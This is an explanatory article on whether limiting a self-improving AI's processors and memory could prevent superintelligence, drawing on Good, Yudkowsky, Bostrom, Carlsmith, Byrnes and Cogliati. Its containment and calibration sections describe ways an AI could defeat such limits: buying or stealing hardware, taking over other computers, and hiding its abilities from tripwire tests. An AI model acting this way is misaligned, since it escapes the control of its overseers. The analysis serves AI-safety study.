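# Limiting a self-improving AI's hardware: can it prevent superintelligence?

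## What a seed AI is, and the proposal to withhold hardware from it

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence able to improve its own design, so that each version can build a better one. Some computer scientists and philosophers expect that this process could continue until it produced a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, so one family of proposals tries to stop a seed AI from becoming one. Among the simplest is to give the system so few processors and so little memory that it cannot improve itself beyond a certain point, however well it programs. Part of the appeal is that inspectors can count chips, while the inner workings of a modern AI are very hard to interpret.

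### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that makes self-improvement alarming. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. He left open whether this would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its best-known form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that human intelligence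 would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if each gain in intelligence makes possible another gain of similar size. The philosopher David Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) explains that if more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation, then a system that can build a slightly better successor leads, after enough generations, to a superintelligence. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the series can level off well short of that.

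Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as an open quantitative question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron brought about. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. By analogy, returns on intelligence below one would give a "fizzle", returns slightly above one would give growth like that of the world economy, and returns far above one would give Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky says he argues nothing from the analogy, since uranium atoms have no intelligence and an intelligence explosion need not resemble a nuclear pile. Adding bricks to the pile raised *k*, and the proposal to limit a seed AI's hardware similarly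 rests on the hope that, with little enough hardware, self-improvement will never sustain itself.

Good had already described the two ways a machine might improve. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. People would educate the baby Newton, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was both bigger and "far more economical". A bigger machine has more components, and a more economical one gets more thinking out of each component. Good also suggested that a selfish machine, unwilling to design its own replacement, might be allowed to improve itself "by becoming larger" instead. A hardware limit prevents a machine from growing larger but does not directly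 prevent it from becoming more economical.

Good also did not expect the first ultraintelligent machine to be small. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he thought computers would probably come to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of components working at once.

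### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defined it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the brain that acquires it has stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. A seed AI improves the system that makes the improvements, which he calls strong self-improvement. This gives a seed AI no advantage until it has some general intelligence, and Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages.

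Yudkowsky listed the ability to absorb new hardware as one advantage an AI would have over a human mind. A project with an impressive result might attract money and buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power. For comparison, he estimated that the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans.

Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement more narrowly. Adding memory or faster processors makes almost any program perform better, he observes, but it does not make the program better at improving itself. A system that buys more memory therefore does not qualify, though one that engineers a faster kind of memory would. On his account, hardware mostly speeds a system up, while new algorithms improve its ability to improve. If he is right, a hardware limit does not directly restrict the most important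 part of the process, although the search for new algorithms itself uses hardware. Purchased hardware could also make a system dangerously capable, even if buying it does not count as recursive self-improvement.

In 2026 AI companies report that their models, under human supervision, do a growing share of the coding and research for new models. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its Claude models were generating more than 80% of the code merged into its codebases, and that human review of this code had become a new bottleneck. The figure is the company's own, and the share of code that models write is a poor guide to whether people or models supply the ideas. Yampolskiy would class this division of work as indirect recursive improvement, because people and machines both contribute. In direct recursive improvement, the system makes all the modifications itself. Current practice resembles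 a stage that Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which the AI has taken over a significant portion of the programmers' work but their creativity still drives overall progress. Because these systems run in very large data centres, their record is not direct evidence of what a seed AI could do on a few processors.

### Processors, memory and compute

A processor is any chip that does the AI's calculations, including accelerators, the specialised chips that fill data centres. Its speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Memory holds the numbers that the processor needs to access quickly. For a modern AI, these include its parameters, the values learned in training that determine how it responds.

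The word "compute" can mean either a rate of calculation, in FLOP/s, or a total amount of it, in FLOP. A thousand processors that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s will perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A hundred of them will reach the same total in 1,000 days, provided that the job fits on the smaller machine. Limiting the number of processors therefore limits the total only if the running time is also limited. Memory limits work differently, because a program too big for the available memory has to keep fetching data from slower storage, and if there is no such storage, it cannot run in that form at all.

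Counting processors is also a weak limit because processors differ in speed. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fast computer can imitate many slow components working in parallel by simulating them one after another, but neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, cannot make up for their slowness with numbers in the same way. A few fast chips can therefore replace many slow ones, so a sensible hardware limit has to specify speed and memory as well as number.

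An AI developer uses compute in three ways:

- **Training** makes the model. The computer works through a very large body of examples or practice tasks and adjusts the parameters as it goes.
- **Running** the finished model produces its answers and actions. Each answer is cheap next to the cost of training, but a developer may run many copies, or let one copy work on a problem for a long time.
- **Experimenting** means training and testing trial models to find out which changes to the design are worth keeping.

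A self-improving system built like today's models would need compute to run while it thought of a change, to test the change by experiment, and to train a successor that incorporated it. A machine with ample hardware for the first step might have far too little for the last, so an owner could in principle let an AI run on hardware that was useless for training its replacement. However, the size of the machine an AI runs on can be a misleading guide to its abilities. A developer may train a model in a huge data centre and then move it to a small computer, where it keeps the benefit of all the compute used to train it. Other designs need not divide the work this way. A program that improved itself by rewriting its source code might have little to retrain.

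### What exactly the limit restricts

"Limiting hardware" can refer to two different policies. The owner of an AI system can run it on a particular computer and refuse to add more hardware. Or governments can restrict the world's supply of powerful chips so that no one has enough to build a superintelligence, as in Anthony Berglas's proposed moratorium on faster computers. An owner can act without anyone's permission, but can limit only their own system. A restriction on supply would cover every project, including those whose builders have no interest in safety, but it would need wide agreement and enforcement.

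Withholding hardware from an AI is different from cutting off its communications. A table of control methods in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes "boxing", which confines a system physically or restricts its sensors and its means of acting, from "stunting", which runs it on inferior hardware or gives it inferior data. Either measure can be used alone, for example by running an AI in a vast data centre with no outside connection or on an old laptop with internet access.

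A hardware limit on a single AI system means little until someone defines what counts as one system. Good observed in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". By that reasoning, ten closely connected computers, each at the limit, might count as one computer with ten times the permitted hardware.

### The containment argument

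People have made the proposal in quite concrete terms. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, would restrict the computers that run unknown AI algorithms. On its back-of-the-envelope calculations, 64 KiB of total storage would definitely prevent an AI from gaining independence and 2 MiB very likely would. Two mebibytes is about the size of one photograph from a phone. Behind this and similar proposals lies an argument with five premises:

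1. Superintelligence needs more than some amount of hardware.
2. People can set a limit below that amount.
3. Better software cannot make up the difference.
4. The system cannot obtain more hardware.
5. Nobody else gives a similar system more.

If all five premises are true, neither a seed AI under the hardware limit nor any similar system elsewhere will reach superintelligence. Each premise supports a different step of the argument, so the step that fails depends on which premise is false.

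It is hard to dispute that superintelligence needs some hardware, since, as Yampolskiy notes, any software relies on hardware for memory, communication and processing. But the proposal works only if superintelligence needs so much hardware that a computer with less is still worth owning. If a superintelligence could run on a pocket calculator, the only safe limit would rule out computers altogether, and containing the AI would be the same as not building it.

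Even if there is a substantial threshold, we might not know where it lies. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* places it somewhere between a single Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer that is almost certainly safe, and the ten largest supercomputers, any of which could almost certainly run an extremely powerful general AI. The post points out that engineers can handle uranium safely because they have a science of nuclear criticality, but we have no comparable way to predict whether a computer with a given architecture, speed, memory and running time could "take off". Without one, people might trust a limit that is too high. They would also have to decide what to prevent. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* distinguishes a limit meant to prevent superintelligence from one meant to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A limit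 meant to prevent AGI would have to be much lower if, as the post suggests, a high-end personal computer can already run an AGI.

The premise about software addresses the possibility that better algorithms could lower the amount of hardware needed for superintelligence. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists the ways an AI could reinvest its intelligence in itself: more computing power, faster computers and improved algorithms. An effective hardware limit rules out the first two. If improved algorithms can substitute for them, an AI could become superintelligent on the hardware its owner allotted, and counting its chips would not reveal the change.

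A correctly placed limit might still fail because the system gets around it. Yudkowsky's picture of a rapid takeoff includes an AI that buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware on existing servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He thinks the comparison with uranium fails here. Fermi's colleagues controlled their pile with rods that absorbed neutrons, and nothing in the pile acted to remove them. An AI with a use for more hardware might get around its limit, in which case the limit would determine only how much hardware it started with.

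The last premise concerns other developers. Even if the contained system always obeyed its limit, a rival laboratory could run a similar program on a thousand times the hardware and produce a superintelligence. An owner cannot prevent this by restricting a single machine, which is the main reason to consider restricting the supply of chips.

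## How much hardware would be too much

Limiting an AI's hardware can prevent superintelligence only if the limits on speed and memory are below what superintelligence needs. Nobody can measure that threshold directly without building a superintelligence, so researchers have reasoned from the human brain and from the computers that people have owned for decades without creating a dangerous AI.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

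Prominent estimates of the computing power that would match a human brain range from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power, starting from the retina. The retina detects edges in what the eye sees, and robot vision programs do much the same job, so the computation those programs need approximates the retina's. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives about 10^13 FLOP/s, according to *Moore's Law*, a page of an unofficial wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) gives Moravec's estimate as 100 million instructions per second. This is probably an error, because it would make an ordinary desktop computer of the late 1990s as powerful as a brain.

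Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing speed from its number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses in all. Trazzi and Yampolskiy report that Bostrom put the brain's speed at no more than about 10^17 operations per second, or 200 per synapse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a calculation that *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* cites, also allowed 200 operations per second for each connection between neurons, but he assumed only 10^14 connections. That gave him 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and he thought even this might be too high.

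*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough of these investigations. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and considered four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to put a ceiling on its computation, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the amount of information that moves around the brain.

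Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, sets out the arithmetic behind it:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Each synapse therefore accounts for between 0.1 and 100 FLOP per second, compared with the 200 Bostrom allowed. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he sees an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. In 2020, a single processor costing about $10,000 exceeded the bottom of his main range, but exceeding the top took a supercomputer such as Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion.

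### Why the brain sets no minimum

These estimates all concern how much computing power would be enough, but setting a limit requires knowing how much would be too little, and the brain gives hardly any evidence about that. Carlsmith says his methods do not directly reveal the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task may differ from the brain's. Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the minimum might be 10^12 or 10^9, and a limit just under 10^15 would then be far too high.

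*Moore's Law* describes a similar objection that Yudkowsky made to Moravec's forecasts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that an AGI must too. He saw no better reason to infer that an AGI must do as much computation as a brain.

Byrnes gives two examples of how much extra computation a detailed simulation can take. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. He also describes a programmer who tried to reproduce the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, perfectly in software. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, but the programmer struggled to get his emulator to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had run the same games perfectly well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes expects that a program using the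 brain's methods without simulating its neurons would similarly need much less computation. He guesses about 100 times less, but doesn't justify that number.

For some tasks the saving is far larger. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's observation that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person. Byrnes roughly estimates that such a program may have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outdo people at both. The chess example shows that the brain can be a very poor guide to the minimum hardware a task needs, but chess is much narrower than science, so the example doesn't show how poor a guide the brain is for general intelligence.

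An AI might also need more hardware than a brain. Evolution may have given the brain finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a long time to reproduce. If so, early AIs would need extra computing power to make up for their clumsier design. The estimates are also for human-level performance, and a superintelligence might need more. But a seed AI that could do AI research as well as a good human researcher could at least begin to improve itself, so even the hardware for human-level research is a concern.

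### A ladder of computers

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati ranks five real machines by how confident he is that they could, or could not, run a dangerous AGI.

| Computer | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cogliati's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10^4 | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975 | 8 MiB | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably safe from creating an AGI by accident |
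| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist computer | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson, as of 2011 | 16 TiB | 8 × 10^13 | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 1,000 TiB | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly dangerous |

Cogliati's case against the largest supercomputers starts from Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed. He argues that a computer three times as fast could run a superintelligence, because it could use more efficient algorithms than the brain does and could turn all its hardware to one problem at a time, which neurons cannot do quickly. This argument is at least as uncertain as the brain estimates, and Cogliati does not explain why a factor of three would produce a superintelligence rather than a somewhat quicker person.

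Cogliati puts Watson on the dangerous side because he calculates that it could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model that he suspects was close to an AGI. He describes LaMDA's training as 123 teraflops (1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s) sustained for 57.7 days, which Watson could have matched in under a year. This appears to be a mistake. In Google's paper on LaMDA, 123 teraflops is the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024 of them, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Watson would have needed about 140 years to do the same training. It could still have run LaMDA once somebody else had trained it, since the model's 137 billion parameters take up only about half a terabyte. The calculation therefore supports a weaker claim, that a computer like Watson is dangerous if its owner can obtain a dangerous model that someone else has trained.

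The Raspberry Pi can run some language models, and Cogliati does not know whether a single one is safe. About 6,000 of them would equal Watson's speed, so he thinks clusters of thousands are probably dangerous even if one alone is safe.

Cogliati's argument for the Cray-1 is that programmers have had computers of this class for nearly half a century, and on their desks since the late 1990s, without creating an AGI. Evolution has not produced general intelligence on a similar scale either. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which Cogliati considers comparable to a Cray-1 in memory and in some sense superior in computing power. This is reasonable evidence that nobody will stumble on an AGI for such a computer, but much weaker evidence about a seed AI, which is meant to find programs that people have missed. Cogliati also applies the test unevenly. Computers as powerful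 as Watson had existed for more than a decade when he wrote, again without an AGI, but he does not count this in their favour. He replies that people have learned more about AI in the meantime, and that we could only be discussing the question in a world where no disaster had happened, but both replies also apply to the Cray-1.

The fastest machine on the ladder is 2.4 trillion times faster than the slowest, and Cogliati says he is not sure how to narrow the gap. He suggests some fairly safe experiments, such as finding the least memory and speed with which a program can play chess or Go at an expert level. Another would measure how much computing power a program needs to design a self-copying machine in an artificial world whose rules it has not seen before. The results would apply to particular skills and to the best software found so far, so a better program could still do the same task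 with less hardware.

### The argument from memory

The Commodore 64 is the only computer for which Cogliati has an argument that does not depend on experience. An AI might escape control by manipulating people, manipulating its physical surroundings or taking over other computers. Manipulating people probably requires fluent language, and manipulating the surroundings requires some ability to simulate them. He therefore tries to show that a small enough memory rules out both.

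A Commodore 64 has 65,536 bytes of memory. A fluent speaker of English knows around 20,000 words, and a plain list of 10,000, without definitions, takes up 75,880 bytes. Simulating a cube of 1,000 particles could also exceed the machine's memory. If the program stores three quantities for each particle, with three numbers per quantity and four bytes per number, at both the start and the end, the data takes up 72,000 bytes.

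Cogliati thinks it should be possible to prove that even 512 KiB is too little for a program to use language fluently. Modern language programs represent each word by a list of at least 100 numbers, so at one byte per number, 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words. SHRDLU, an early program that could converse in English, would fit in 512 KiB, but it had a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words and could talk only about toy blocks.

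These sums are suggestive but not yet a proof. Cogliati acknowledges that compression could shrink the word list, and another design might not need to represent words as lists of 100 numbers, as current programs do. He also points out that mathematics does not rule out a proof. The theorems on what nobody can determine about a program's behaviour assume a computer with unlimited memory, and a real computer has only a finite number of possible states. For 64 KiB, though, that number has more than 157,000 digits, so nobody could check the states one by one.

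The argument also does not rule out an AI taking over other computers. Viruses have done so for decades without fluent language, and an AI that did the same could gain the memory it lacked. Cogliati therefore vouches only for Commodore 64s without a network connection, and suggests keeping them in cages that block radio signals. With these precautions, the memory argument makes a good case against superintelligence in particular, because an intellect that could not handle ordinary language would fall short of people in many domains.

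Cogliati's claim that fluent language needs more than 512 KiB of memory does not help much with larger computers. A Raspberry Pi with 4 GiB can run a language model, so fluent language needs less than 4 GiB. Even if Cogliati is right, that upper limit is about 8,000 times the lower one.

### The case for a very low threshold

Yudkowsky has suggested that the threshold could be low enough to make most of this ladder dangerous. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he guessed that a superintelligent programmer could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, though getting close could take them a hundred or a thousand years. A home computer from 1995 was at best about as fast as a Cray-1, which Cogliati considers probably safe.

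Byrnes knows of no written justification for either guess, and he doubts the one about the 286. A commenter had objected that processing video in real time takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which is more than a 286 can do. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold what a person knows about the world. He also suspects that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it is needed. Neither objection rules out a slower AI that does not need video, and Byrnes does not apply them to the 1995 computer.

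Byrnes's own estimate is higher, but still low enough to undermine most hardware limits. In 2023 he gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI that was as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann and thought at human speed. He assumed that researchers already knew how to build such an AGI and had spent a few years making it efficient. Using Carlsmith's arithmetic with values near the bottom of each range, he reached a cautious upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than the card's speed of about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

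Memory was the less certain part of the calculation. Byrnes argued that a brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, although its roughly 100 trillion synapses would hold more than 12 terabytes if each stored even one bit. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, which might compress to 10^10 bits, so the whole cortex would hold ten times as much. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with a similar total. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, he raised the bound to about 100 gigabytes. This is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but he kept his headline probabilities. If they are badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and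 make up for it with brute force.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes goes further and proposes that about one gaming card would be enough to train such an AI from scratch as well as run it. He expects a new kind of AI that learns as the brain does, using about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train large language models in 2022. His evidence is the human cortex, which is fairly uniform and grows from instructions that fit in a small genome, yet humans learned farming, mathematics and rocketry with no change to its design. He infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it yet. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that is also unsolved despite a large prize, and whose proof might turn out to be short.

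The cortex shows that some algorithm can learn all these things on the brain's hardware, but not that researchers can find that algorithm or fit it onto one graphics card. Byrnes also believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, and he estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety disagree. But if he is right about the new method, a hardware limit would have to rule out an ordinary gaming PC.

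### What today's methods need

The main argument for a high threshold is that training current systems takes far more computation than running them. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing Go, trained on about five million games. Training LaMDA at the speed of a single RTX 4090 would have taken well over a century.

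Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and AI hardware, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the brain also needs a lot of computation to learn. He estimates that it performs between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP over the first 30 years of life, and he predicts that an AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4, the largest model of its time. He also warns against comparing FLOP alone, because a brain performs about one operation for each byte it moves in or out of memory, while a graphics processor performs 100 to 1,000 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Byrnes reports that Cannell expects training an AGI to take about 1,000 graphics processors because of the memory it would need.

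Other estimates are much higher. According to *Moore's Law*, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, thought that the finished program might run at about 10^16 FLOP/s but that training it would take around 10^33 FLOP. That training figure is a billion times the middle of Cannell's range for a brain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 forecasters gave a median prediction of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers this at least 3,000 times too high and suggests that the forecasters may have assumed no important improvement in algorithms.

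The disagreement is partly about which kind of AI will come first. An engineer who learns for 20 years spends about 20 times as much computation on learning as on a year's work. Byrnes contrasts this with estimates that put the same ratio for language models at several hundred million. If future systems resemble today's, a limit of a few processors would prevent a seed AI from training a successor from scratch in any useful time. The limit would be less effective against fine-tuning, which takes far less compute because it adjusts a model that has already been through most of its training. If researchers find a method that learns with as little compute as a brain, a limit based on language models will be far too high.

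### Bostrom's calibration problem

The owner of an AI could respond to this uncertainty by choosing a very low limit. Bostrom discussed this kind of stunting in *Superintelligence* (2014) and argued that the right amount is hard to judge. Danaher summarises the dilemma in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies: an AI that is stunted too much is just another "dumb" piece of software, while one that is stunted too little may be able to overcome its handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, describes the aim as an AI that is useful but cannot improve itself out of its owner's control.

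Let *U* be the least hardware on which the AI can do useful work, and *T* the least on which it could improve itself beyond control. A limit can be both safe and useful only if *U* is smaller than *T*, and the owner has to know both well enough to choose a figure between them. For a narrow program such as a chess player, *U* is tiny and the gap may be enormous. People would want a seed AI largely for its skill at research and programming, which it would also use to improve itself, so *U* and *T* may be close together. Limiting processors also slows all of an AI's work, so it cannot remove the AI's skill at programming while preserving its skill at chemistry.

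An owner could try to find the gap by experiment, starting with very little hardware and adding more in small steps. At each stage the owner could use Bostrom's "ability tripwires", which Danaher also describes for the IEET, testing the AI regularly and shutting it down if it showed unexpected abilities or improved too quickly. This is more cautious than guessing a limit in advance, but it depends on the tests revealing what the AI can do. An AI that understood it was under observation might hide its abilities until it had enough hardware that discovery no longer mattered. Bostrom also expected developers to grow impatient with tripwires that kept interrupting their work. And if the AI's abilities rose sharply, one small increase in hardware could take it past *T*.

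### Limits matched to the human mind

Trazzi and Yampolskiy tried to put actual numbers on a stunted AI. Their aim is an AGI no more capable than an average person, and they take most of their limits from human psychology:

- Long-term storage should be about 10 megabits. They regard more than about 10 gigabytes as unsafe, because the AI could then keep much of Wikipedia permanently to hand.
- Working memory should hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.
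- The AI should retrieve data more slowly than a person does, take about a tenth of a second over a complex image, and take longer over a decision when the possible choices carry more information.

They decline to set a limit on clock speed. The brain's rhythms run at roughly 10 cycles per second, but a conventional processor that slow might not manage general intelligence in real time. They suggest measuring how often the brain refreshes its thoughts, or building the AI on more brain-like hardware. They also consider capping operations per second at the human rate, but recognise that even a cap below the brain's rate might be too high, since evolution may not have found the most efficient algorithms.

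The storage limit has a weak basis. Trazzi and Yampolskiy take it from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which introduced the test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. In the passage they quote, Turing says only that a store of 10^7 binary digits was practicable at the time. He estimated that the test would require up to 10^9, a hundred times as many. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also mix up bits and bytes, which differ by a factor of eight, so their figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

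More importantly, Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that an AI with limited hardware could still be superintelligent. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Limiting operations per second and working memory can keep an AI from thinking faster than a person, but it could still be a quality superintelligence.

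Writers on hardware limits sometimes confuse speed with quality. Cogliati, for example, says that the same program would be about a million times smarter on Watson than on a Cray-1. Watson is about 500,000 times faster, but whether that makes a program smarter depends on how the program uses the speed. A chess program can use it to look further ahead and choose better moves. But a good chess program on a slow computer will still beat a bad one on a fast computer, and a slow AI with better ideas might likewise outdo a laboratory full of people.

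Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore want to restrict the software too. They would forbid the AI from rewriting its own code, perhaps by encrypting it, and would give it some of the biases that distort human judgement. An AI that obeyed this rule would no longer be a seed AI, so their full design avoids the problem by ruling out self-improvement. They also admit that an AI under such heavy constraints might be unable to show general intelligence, which is the other half of Bostrom's dilemma.

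### Rate, memory and total computation

If the running time is unlimited, the protection from a speed limit depends on how slow the computer is. Suppose training a human-level AI took 10^24 FLOP, the middle of Cannell's range for a human upbringing. A top-ten supercomputer from Cogliati's ladder could do this in about six months. Watson would need 400 years, a Raspberry Pi more than two million years, and a Commodore 64 more than a trillion. At the bottom of the ladder, the protection is effectively permanent. Around Watson's level it is much less secure, because a program that needed a thousandth of the computation would finish in about five months.

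Switching the computer off every night does not cap the AI's total computation if the AI saves its work, because it can resume where it left off. The owner would have to periodically erase what the AI had learned, and would then lose much of the benefit of an AI that learns.

A memory limit can constrain an AI however long the computer runs. Cogliati's claim about the Commodore 64 covers any length of time, while his claim about the supercomputer covers one year. A memory limit works only if it includes every place where the AI can store data, such as the processor's registers and any disk it can write to. Cogliati considers write-once media, such as paper tape, safer than disks of the same capacity.

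Programs can also save memory by doing more computation. Carlsmith notes that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes of memory it would have taken to store the strengths of its synapses, by having the computer regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. A memory limit is therefore safer when combined with a speed limit, which makes this substitution slow. The best-supported memory limit is still the one too low for fluent language, but a computer that small could not do most of the work people now use AI for.

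## How faster processors reduce the number needed

Even an owner who knew how much speed and memory would make an AI dangerous would still have to convert those figures into a number of processors. The arithmetic is simple, but the number depends on the processor model and falls whenever manufacturers release a faster one.

### Counting processors

Suppose a task needs *C* FLOP/s. Each processor has a top speed of *p* FLOP/s, and the program manages to use a fraction *u* of it, called the utilisation. The number of processors needed, rounded up, is:

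N = C / (u × p)

If *p* doubles and nothing else changes, *N* halves.

For example, if *C* is 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and the processors are fully utilised, the task needs about 6 million Cray-1s, 74,000 Raspberry Pi 4Bs or 14 RTX 4090 gaming cards. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* gives the processor speeds used here.

Real programs do not reach full utilisation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a mathematical model of how chips generate text to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an openly available language model, on Nvidia hardware. The fit suggested that the chips reached about 65% of their advertised speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck. At that utilisation, the task would need 22 gaming cards instead of 14.

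The number of processors needed also depends on memory. If the program occupies *M* bytes and each processor has *m* bytes of memory, the program needs at least M / m processors. Cogliati calculates this for Google's LaMDA. Its 137 billion parameters take up 548 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, which requires 23 cards with 24 gigabytes each. Training the model would require more cards, because the computer has to store other numbers besides the parameters.

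The owner needs whichever count is larger. The table below gives both counts for a program of LaMDA's size that must run at 10^15 FLOP/s. It also includes the Rubin, a leading chip of 2026, at the speed Nvidia lists for 32-bit numbers.

| Processor | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Number needed for speed | Number needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 8 MiB | 6,250,000 | 65,000 |
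| Raspberry Pi 4B | 1.35 × 10^10 | 4 GiB | 74,000 | 128 |
| RTX 4090 | 7.3 × 10^13 | 24 GB | 14 | 23 |
| Rubin | 1.3 × 10^14 | 288 GB | 8 | 2 |

Speed determines how many Cray-1s, Raspberry Pis or Rubins this program needs, but memory determines how many gaming cards it needs. Fourteen gaming cards would be fast enough but could not hold the program in memory, so an inspector who looked only at speed would underestimate the number needed.

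### Numerical precision

The table compares processors only approximately, because a processor's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that a format with more bits represents a number more precisely but takes more storage and computation. Over time, AI developers have moved to formats with fewer bits, and chip designers have built hardware for those formats.

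Nvidia lists these speeds for a single Rubin:

| Format | Speed (FLOP/s) | Rubins needed for 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 31 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 8 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 1 |
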